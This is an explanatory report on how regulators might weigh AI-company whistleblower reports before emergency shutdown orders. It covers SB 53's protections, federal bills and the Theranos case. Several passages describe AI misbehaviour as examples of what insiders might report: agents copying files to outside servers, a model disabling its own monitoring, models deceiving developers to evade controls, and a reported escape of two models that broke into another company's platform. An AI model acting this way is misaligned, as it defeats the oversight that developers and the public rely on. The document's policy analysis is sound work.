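# Insider and whistleblower reports as evidence for emergency action against AI developers

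## What insiders can report and what an emergency order needs

An insider report is a disclosure by someone whose work gives them knowledge of an organisation that the public lacks. At an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the insider may be an employee, a contractor, or an outside evaluator given access to test the company's models. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a board member, or a regulator. A report to a regulator may lead to an emergency order, which requires the developer to stop or restrict an activity at once, before the developer has had a full hearing.

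In 2026 it became a practical question how much an insider's word should count towards such an order. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations in November that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous. The state legislature would first have to create that power. Less than two weeks after the recommendations were released, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a federal power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

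### Why regulators depend on insiders

According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), AI companies already use models internally, sometimes long before release, and may have strong commercial reasons never to release their best future models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders don't notice problems with these models. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it, and journalists and rivals take an interest, whether or not the developer wants them to. None of this happens with a model used only inside the company. An internal model may also be riskier, because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the model may have access to the company's code and be able to launch training runs.

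Kwon and Casper point out that the two state laws on the most capable models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data or raw incident logs, and that neither law gives the state an independent way to check the summaries. The power to demand more information doesn't help much if the regulator doesn't know what to demand, or from whom. Under a proposed federal law they examine, a company could run a highly capable internal system in breach of its duties for years, and nobody would find out unless a whistleblower spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

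Developers have legitimate reasons for some of their secrecy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that figures on computing power reveal research strategy, descriptions of how staff use a model reveal workflows, and details of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get round them. They think redacted summaries for the public and fuller disclosure to regulators would address most of these concerns. Until companies do that, whistleblowers are probably the only way for regulators to learn whether a developer applies its own voluntary safety standards, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues.

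Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors named in the papers on three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A company would struggle to hide a large violation from all of those people, but it might manage to keep one within a small, loyal group. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, there are also fewer people to notice a violation.

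Before reporting a problem, even a well-placed insider has to recognise it, see why a regulator would care, and accept the risk to their career. Kwon and Casper add that reports of things going wrong do not show a regulator what normal operation looks like. For example, if an engineer reports that a model set off a security alarm forty times in March, the regulator can't tell whether forty is a lot without the figures for other months.

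### Four kinds of claim

An insider's report usually contains several claims, and some are much easier for a regulator to check than others. The examples below are invented, except where a name is given.

A *dated incident* is the easiest kind of report to check. Suppose an insider says that on the night of 3 March an AI agent used an engineer's password to copy files to a server outside the company, and that the security team shut it off at four in the morning. If this happened, there should be access logs, a security ticket and several people who were up that night dealing with it. If the records show nothing of the kind, the claim is hard to believe. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, so for two weeks an insider's account may be the only one the state has. The November recommendations would cut that deadline to 48 hours.

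A *measured capability*, such as "In May the unreleased model broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks; the model now on sale manages 3", takes more work to check. The regulator can ask for the test report to see whether somebody got that result. The result could still be wrong, since the harder tests of this sort are difficult to run reliably and depend on careful choices of method, as Charnock and colleagues note. Repeating the test requires the same tasks, settings and model, but the model may not exist for long because companies can retrain internal models continuously. A regulator can therefore use a preservation order, which requires a company to keep its records, logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) unchanged while somebody checks the insider's report.

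Insiders may also report the *concealment* of an incident or a capability, for example that "the head of safety took the May result out of the summary before it went to the state." The regulator can easily check whether the result was left out, since it already has the summary and needs only the internal document for comparison. It is harder to establish what people knew and meant. When the law asks for a summary, somebody has to leave things out, and an omission that looks damning to the engineer who ran the test may have looked like ordinary editing to the person who made it. Messages and drafts can settle the question of intent, which usually can't be resolved by comparing the two documents alone.

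A *prediction or judgement of danger*, such as "the next model will slip out of the company's control within a year", is the hardest kind of report to check, because a regulator can't confirm it from logs. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI (quoted in The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). His experience is a reason to listen to him, but a regulator can check only the reasons he gave. One of them was an incident in July in which two OpenAI models got out of a contained environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform run by another company. That claim is easier to check than his prediction because it includes a date and a victim outside OpenAI.

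A sensible first step is therefore to check each part of a report separately. Predictions still matter, because every emergency order is meant to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet and so rests on one. A confirmed break-in last March does not by itself show that something terrible is about to happen in June. It seems better for the regulator to make that prediction itself, from incidents and measurements it has checked, than to adopt the one in the report.

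### Why emergency orders lean on early evidence

In ordinary enforcement, a regulator investigates and hears from the company before deciding. An emergency order is issued before most of that can happen. The official who signs it may have only the insider's account, whatever the agency could check in a few hours or days, and perhaps a hurried reply from the developer. The order may therefore rest on a mistake, such as a misread log, that a hearing would have caught.

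The California proposal shows how a legislature might guard against this. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves. In that case the agency would normally have spoken to the company first, and the company's answers, whether straight or evasive, would be part of the early evidence.

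A regulator with doubts has options short of a shutdown. Baker and colleagues describe escalating steps for inspectors who suspect a breach of an international AI agreement but can't prove it. The inspectors can ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or team, then inspect more intrusively than the rules normally allow, and in extreme cases demand that computing clusters be shut down during the investigation. The same approach can apply to the length of a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any worried member of staff could trigger an initial stop, with more senior approval needed the longer it lasts. That design is for a single project policing itself, where the people who stop the work can also restart it the same afternoon. A government order is slower to undo, so it probably needs more evidence, but the principle that a short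 stop needs less evidence than a long one still applies.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A regulator who must decide quickly might mistakenly halt a safe project or fail to halt a dangerous one.

The first error mostly hurts the developer. When Anthropic put off training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times reported. He has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day, rebounding from a slide. But Anthropic chose its delay and could plan for it. A sudden order against one company, while its rivals carry on, would presumably hurt more. If the order covered a model already on sale, it would also hurt customers who built their work on that model.

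False reports can also give companies less reason to obey the rules, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). The paper draws on economic work on whistleblower rewards to argue that if false reports succeed often enough, companies will expect punishment whether they obey or not.

The second error harms the victims of the cyberattack, the weapon or the runaway system, who have no part in the decision and can't appeal it. Some of these harms can't be reversed. The reporter has also taken a risk for nothing, and colleagues who were thinking of speaking up may be discouraged. In Beri and Baker's cases, all the whistleblowers went on to report, but at least 40 per cent were troubled by doubts that anyone would act on a report.

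A company under a wrongful order will quickly challenge it in court. The people who would be harmed by a danger the agency missed do not yet know who they are, so an official who wants to avoid a fight has a reason to wait. But agencies also have to allow for the many reports that come to nothing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and only 47 whistleblowers received awards. The number of awards does not measure how many tips were true, because awards come out of penalties and many accurate tips never lead to a penalty. Judging by these figures, though, an agency that ordered a halt after every alarming message would probably be wrong most of the time.

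How sure a regulator needs to be depends on how bad the feared harm is and how much damage a halt would do. An agency can reduce that damage by ordering a more limited measure.

### Protection is a separate question from reliability

Whether a whistleblower's report is good enough to act on is a separate question from whether the law should protect them from retaliation (dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other harm for reporting), though people often confuse the two. A whistleblower may deserve protection even if their report is too weak to act on, and a report may be strong enough to act on even if the person who made it doesn't deserve protection.

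Existing whistleblower laws tend to protect people who belong to a covered group, report on a qualifying subject and use an approved channel, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Many of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators consider covering "good faith" reports of risk. Good faith is a sensible test for protection, since hardly anyone would report if they could lose their job over an honest mistake. But it is nearly useless for judging whether a report is true, because an engineer can sincerely misread a log.

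The November recommendations would extend California's protections to contractors and former employees, which implies that the law now leaves them out. A contractor who hands over an access log today has a weaker legal position than an employee would, even if the log is just as genuine.

A grudge doesn't show that a whistleblower's report is false. Companies like to describe critics as disgruntled, and quite often they may be right. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least a third of the whistleblowers appeared to hold a grudge, though at least 87 per cent had moral reasons. The sample consists of well-known cases in which the report succeeded, so it can't show how often a grudge produces a false report, but it does show that resentful people bring true ones. Retaliation, which 57 to 67 per cent of these whistleblowers suffered, doesn't prove that a report was accurate, because a company may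 punish an employee for a damaging mistake as well as for a damaging truth.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions help with any case, whether it comes from an AI company, a blood-testing laboratory or a food factory.

1. **Who reported?** This covers the person's job and also the number of independent sources. If ten people repeat a claim and all of them had it from the same colleague, it is a single-source report.

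2. **How did they know?** The basis of knowledge may be that the reporter saw the event, read a record of it, heard about it from someone else or inferred it. Position matters too. Going by Baker and colleagues' breakdown of who would know what, the staff who run a computing cluster are well placed to notice a training run that nobody declared, while the researchers on a model are the ones who could tell that a test result was false.

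3. **What was corroborated?** Corroboration is evidence for a claim that does not depend on the person who first made it. An earlier complaint by the same person is a borderline case. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample went to someone inside the organisation first, and a dated internal email can show that the reporter did not make the story up after a quarrel. It still isn't a second witness.

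4. **What was done, and how fast?** The clock starts earlier than the regulator's file suggests, because the company may have had the same warning months before. What matters is which steps the authorities took before they acted, and whether something smaller than a halt was open to them.

5. **What happened to the reporter?** The answer says little about whether the report was true. It bears on the investigation all the same, since a dismissed employee loses access to the records that would settle the matter, and on whether the next person who sees something will come forward.

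## California's SB 53 and the laws that protect AI employees who report

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is California's main law on the most capable AI models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts safety and reporting duties on developers, through a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code, and protects some of their employees from retaliation, through sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

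The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more duties. Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Both lists have probably grown since.

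### Who can report what

Section 1107.1 protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death, injury or property damage results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
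- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It's unclear how many employees this covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI suggests that a broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent unauthorised access to the weights. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risk.

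A covered employee can report a danger to public health or safety even when the company has broken no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition if a person directs the model to carry it out.

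Section 1107.1 also protects covered employees who report that the company has breached SB 53. In either case, they can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

LawAI correctly maintains that all employees have protection when they report a breach of SB 53, although section 1107.1 covers only this limited group. An older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about a suspected violation of state or federal law, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. SB 53 is a state law, so this protection covers reports that a developer breached it. Section 1107.1 also expressly preserves the rights of employees "who are not covered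 employees" to report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5. The legal database FindLaw reproduces both sections.

| | Covered employee | Any other employee | Contractor or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of SB 53 | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | Generally no protection |
| Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Section 1107.1 | No protection | No protection |
| Smaller danger, no law broken | No protection | No protection | No protection |

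The top row of the table covers many safety failures, because SB 53 made them breaches of the law. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. For example, if a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release and then releases a model without one, a marketing assistant who notices can report it with protection.

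How much this protection helps depends on what the company has promised, because an employee can't report the breach of a promise that the company never made. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms.

Section 1102.5 also makes an exception for employers' actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Section 1107.1 has no such exception. An engineer outside the safety team who sends the state a confidential test report may have to argue that the company punished them for reporting a violation of the law and not for leaking a secret. An employee covered by section 1107.1 who sends the same report is probably safer.

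### Internal reports and remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

The anonymity may not last. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and if only eight people had access to a test result, the company could easily identify the person who reported it. Employees also need only good faith to use the internal channel, but they need "reasonable cause to believe" the report in order to claim retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if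 the company identifies and punishes them.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in every workplace or by notifying them in writing at least once a year. Developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule matters most after a dismissal, such as OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026, because the employer holds most of the records of its reasons.

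A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals.

The financial penalties for retaliation are small. Section 1102.5 provides for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which LawAI thinks will not deter a company with revenue of more than $500 million. SB 53's larger fines apply to developers that breach their safety and reporting duties, not to retaliation. SB 53 lets a successful employee recover legal fees but, as *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out, does not specify back pay or damages. Employees may therefore have to litigate over what else they can recover,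 though LawAI expects that damages would be available.

An employee can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, normally within a year of the retaliation. But *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, the California Department of Industrial Relations' list of laws that the Commissioner enforces, includes nothing between sections 1102.5 and 1137, where SB 53's whistleblower protections fall. A covered employee who reported a danger but no breach of the law may therefore have to go to court.

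### What happens to a report at the Attorney General's office

SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate a covered employee's report, reply to the employee or decide anything by a deadline. By contrast, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it. The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety when doing so.

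Calls to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees may use, get slightly firmer treatment. Under section 1102.7, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the office must refer calls to the appropriate authority "for review and possible investigation". Officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore overstated, although this duty covers only the hotline and only the initial review.

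There may be no appropriate authority to handle a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Suppose a covered employee reports that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent, and that the company has fully complied with its framework. The Attorney General can forward the report to the Governor but can do little else under SB 53 alone.

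If an employee's report reveals that a large frontier developer has broken the law, the Attorney General can sue the developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they too must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

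SB 53 does not provide for a halt to training or deployment. The temporary orders in section 1107.1 only protect an employee's job. The Attorney General must use other laws to seek stronger orders, as he did in November 2026 when he sought injunctions against OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

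A report is also of little use to an office that can't understand it. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, ran among employees at leading AI companies. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, but a unanimous result is still striking. The Attorney General's office had by then announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

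Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the Attorney General's office handles reports, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a reporter's confidentiality, so it may contain little more than totals.

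### What developers must report themselves

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, whether or not an employee has complained. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. On the Office's form, the developer gives the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

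The Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. The public can't obtain the underlying reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the versions that lawmakers receive may omit what companies describe as trade secrets.

Many alarming events don't count as incidents the company has to report. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Property damage isn't enough, though it can count under section 1107, in FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code. If an AI agent copies files to a server outside the company and nobody is hurt, the company has to report it only if the agent used deception to get around the company's controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could dispute whether the agent's actions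 met that standard until well after the 15-day reporting deadline.

A dangerous test result doesn't count as an incident either. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. But Ganz and Koch point out that a developer has no duty to update its published assessment if it later discovers a new risk, or to act on that risk before harm occurs. In practice, the state may depend on an employee to warn it in time.

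Missing a reporting deadline breaches SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe the company hid a reportable incident and reports it. The employee can go directly to the Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public but doesn't have to review them.

### A test for protection, not for action

SB 53 does not define "reasonable cause to believe," but LawAI describes it as a standard generally considered friendly to whistleblowers. An employee who had good reasons for the belief meets the standard even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

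Suppose a safety engineer finds a log in which a model appears to have switched off its own monitoring. She checks the times, a colleague agrees with her reading, and she reports it to the Attorney General. A week later it turns out that a technician had switched the monitoring off for maintenance. The engineer should keep her protection because she had good reasons for her belief, but the state has no case against the developer.

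The test therefore determines when a company may not retaliate against an employee for reporting. SB 53 sets no standard for how strong a report must be before the state acts on it, and it hardly needs one, because it does not authorize the state to take urgent action. To collect a penalty, the Attorney General must bring a civil case and prove the violation.

A legislature creating a shutdown power would be wrong to borrow "reasonable cause" from the Labor Code as the test for an emergency order. An honest mistake in a protected report usually leads to an investigation that finds nothing, but under that test it could shut down a developer. The "compelling evidence" wording in California's November recommendations is a better starting point.

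### Criticisms and replies

Most of the criticism of SB 53 concerns whom it protects. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed this to safety staff. Ganz and Koch add that protections for outside evaluators were removed at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a serious concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public.

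Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the Public Press. He argued that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. LawAI sees one advantage in limiting the protections to safety staff, who are likely to make better-informed reports.

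SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not leaks to newspapers, and the public can't obtain covered employees' reports through records requests. Protecting more people who report would therefore put fewer secrets at risk than Gandhi suggests. His argument seems weakest for outside evaluators, who are a small group, already see confidential models, and don't have the developer's reasons to play down a bad result. California's November recommendations include extending protection to contractors, which might cover some of these evaluators.

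Critics also object to how serious a danger must be before SB 53 protects employees who report it. The statute's list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report, and nobody has to prove a prediction. The Public Press misread the statute when it reported that employees are protected only after harm has occurred or if they accurately predict a catastrophe, as did Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, who said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was essentially right when he told the paper that employees can report "before or after" the harm.

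The critics have a stronger case against the threshold itself. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently doesn't meet it, while New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A risk of hundreds of deaths may also fall short if they would happen at different times and in different ways, because SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. An engineer who is confident that a model is dangerous may not know whether it would kill 30 people or 300, and a careful lawyer might advise the engineer to keep quiet.

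LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, such as going to the press, even when danger is imminent. This keeps trade secrets out of the newspapers, but it leaves an employee with nowhere else to go if the Attorney General receives a warning and can't act on it. LawAI and Luskin doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the statute points to California's, since it requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature on these disclosures, and the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

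Section 1102.5 already forbids retaliation against an employee because a family member reported a violation of the law. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out whistleblowers' relatives, who often work in the same industry, but this gap is smaller than LawAI suggests. Relatives lack protection only when the report concerns a danger that breaks no law.

Other late amendments made the state more dependent on whistleblowers. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The maximum fine for catastrophic incidents fell from $10 million to $1 million, the Public Press reported. When the Public Press asked Wiener why the late changes were made, he said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to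 name the people involved.

### The EU channel and the federal bills

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders who can't find an expert office at home might report to the EU AI Office. The office oversees the most capable general-purpose models for the European Commission, and had just opened a whistleblowing channel when Ganz and Koch wrote about SB 53. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, but that may not help an engineer in San Francisco. Section 1107.1 does not list foreign regulators among the people to whom a covered employee can report, so an engineer who reported only to the EU AI Office would be taking a considerable risk.

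The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of SB 53's gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, but it had not become law by mid-July 2026. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Reporters could go to any member of Congress as well as to regulators, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

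The bill also has gaps. It protects reports of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", and Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. It does not cover breaches of state laws such as SB 53, or the staff of independent evaluation organisations, who are neither employees nor contractors of the developer.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would offer employees less protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). They had not formally introduced it when Bullock analysed it that summer. Its whistleblower section protects only reports of violations of federal law, which Bullock considers nearly redundant because California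 and other states already protect such reports. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to strengthen the section.

The draft could also weaken Californian employees' current protection. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and Bullock's analysis suggests that SB 53 would be one of them. The draft would put similar duties on developers under federal law, so employees could still report breaches of those duties. But if courts held that the draft also displaced section 1107.1, safety researchers would lose the only Californian provision that protects them when they report a catastrophic danger at a company that has broken no law.

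## Theranos: a former employee's letter and a federal inspection

Theranos was a California company that promised to run a full range of blood tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, and by 2015 investors valued it at $9 billion. It began selling tests to the public in late 2013, mostly through Walgreens drugstores. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), a Wall Street Journal investigation, cited a former senior employee who said that in December 2014 Theranos routinely used its own testing machine, the Edison, for only 15 tests. The company advertised more than 240 tests and ran the rest on machines bought from companies such as Siemens. Theranos disputed the figure of 15.

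American laboratories that test patients' samples need a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency. Inspectors visit about every two years. Between visits, laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an outside organisation sends them samples and checks whether their results are close to those of similar laboratories. Erika Cheung, who had worked in Theranos's laboratory, complained to CMS in September 2015. Ten months later, the agency imposed sanctions, including revoking the laboratory's certificate.

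### What Shultz and Cheung saw

Another employee, Tyler Shultz, had reported Theranos to New York State a year and a half before Cheung did. His grandfather, George Shultz, sat on the company's board. In early 2014, according to Carreyrou, Theranos ran some of its proficiency samples both on Edisons and on machines it had bought, and the results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees said that the company's president, Sunny Balwani, then ordered staff to keep the Edisons out of proficiency testing and report only the other machines' results. Federal rules require a laboratory to handle proficiency samples as it handles patients' samples, and Theranos was using Edisons for the same four tests on patients.

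In March 2014 Shultz, whom KQED later identified as the complainant, wrote to New York's public-health laboratory under the alias Colin Ramirez. An official replied that the practice sounded like "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating". The state received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to CMS. KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016) recounts that Shultz also emailed Holmes on 11 April, having "decided he had seen enough" after eight months at the company.

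Theranos later told Carreyrou that it followed an alternative procedure because no other laboratory had comparable technology and because preservatives in the proficiency samples could interfere with the Edison. CMS could have tested that explanation by asking for the procedure and for records of which machine had run each sample. But it inspected the laboratory in December 2013, according to Nusca (2016), and not again until autumn 2015.

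Cheung joined Theranos straight from university and worked there for seven months as a lab associate, KQED reported. She started in research. According to emails that prosecutors later collected, a manager told her and several colleagues in December 2013 that they would have to help in the clinical laboratory, where Theranos tested patients' samples (Cheung and Sivaraman (2013), in *Reassignment to CLIA*). She therefore ran quality checks on the Edison herself, testing samples that contained a known amount of a substance, such as vitamin D, to see whether the machine measured it correctly.

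At Holmes's trial in 2021, Cheung testified that the Edisons "frequently failed" these checks and that the company picked out "the best data points" to make the results look acceptable (KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*). The machine once failed its vitamin D checks, so the laboratory's rules barred her from running patients' samples on it. She said a patient's sample was run anyway after an employee left out some of the data. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* describes emails written at the time, in which Balwani called the results "beyond unacceptable performance" and Holmes asked how fast the company could resolve the problem. Cheung's memory might have shifted in the years before the trial, but the emails confirm that she raised the failures and that both executives knew of them, though not that anyone left out data.

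### Lawyers and private investigators

After Shultz complained to New York, Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets and breaking his non-disclosure agreement. Its lawyers pressed him to name other employees who had talked, and he said private investigators followed him. He and his family had spent more than $400,000 on legal fees by the time KQED reported his story. His grandfather believed Holmes. In a talk described in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, Shultz said his parents told him to sign whatever the company gave him.

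Cheung left without reporting the company to a regulator. She later spoke anonymously to Carreyrou, and Theranos identified his sources and threatened her with legal action before the article appeared, according to TheJournal.ie (2019). She told AsAmNews that a man sat in a car outside her new workplace all day and then handed her a letter. It had the address of a colleague whose sofa she was sleeping on, and she said nobody knew she was staying there. At the trial, a prosecutor showed Holmes receipts for payments to private investigators, but Holmes would not confirm that they were for surveillance (WeMoral's *Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung were the Theranos whistleblowers*).

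Cheung took her concerns to CMS on a lawyer's advice. She had left the company more than a year earlier, and its laboratory had been sending results to patients throughout that time. According to TheJournal.ie, the only thing she would do differently is report Theranos sooner.

### What the complaint gave CMS to check

Cheung told Refinery29 (2019) that she documented the problems and sent them to regulators "so they can go in and detect these deficiencies". According to press accounts of the complaint, it made at least three claims:

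- The Edisons gave "radically different results" within a single day in 2013 and 2014, as Entrepreneur reported. The machines' own records and the quality-control logs could confirm this.
- Theranos diluted its small blood samples to get enough liquid to test. Written procedures and sample records would show whether it did, and how often.
- Managers told staff to keep testing patients despite "major stability, precision and accuracy" problems, in the words that Fierce Biotech's *Regulators probe complaints from former Theranos employees over lab, testing practices* quotes. An inspector could compare the dates of failed checks with the dates of patients' results, though only emails or witnesses could show who gave the instruction.

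Cheung was in a better position to know some of this than the rest. She was at Theranos in December 2013 and stayed seven months in total, so she had left by the summer of 2014. Entrepreneur reports that the complaint described dilution continuing until May 2015. If that date is right, she must have learned about the last year from someone else or assumed that the practice had continued. An inspector didn't need to know which, because he or she could check the records to see whether it had.

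### What the inspectors found

CMS's inspectors finished their work at the laboratory in Newark, California, on 20 November 2015 and received the last important information from Theranos on 23 December. Their report was 121 pages long. According to Managed Care's *Federal Report*, 29 per cent of the quality checks on the Edisons in October 2014 fell outside the range Theranos itself considered acceptable. CBS News reported that the inspectors also found unqualified staff and freezers at the wrong temperature.

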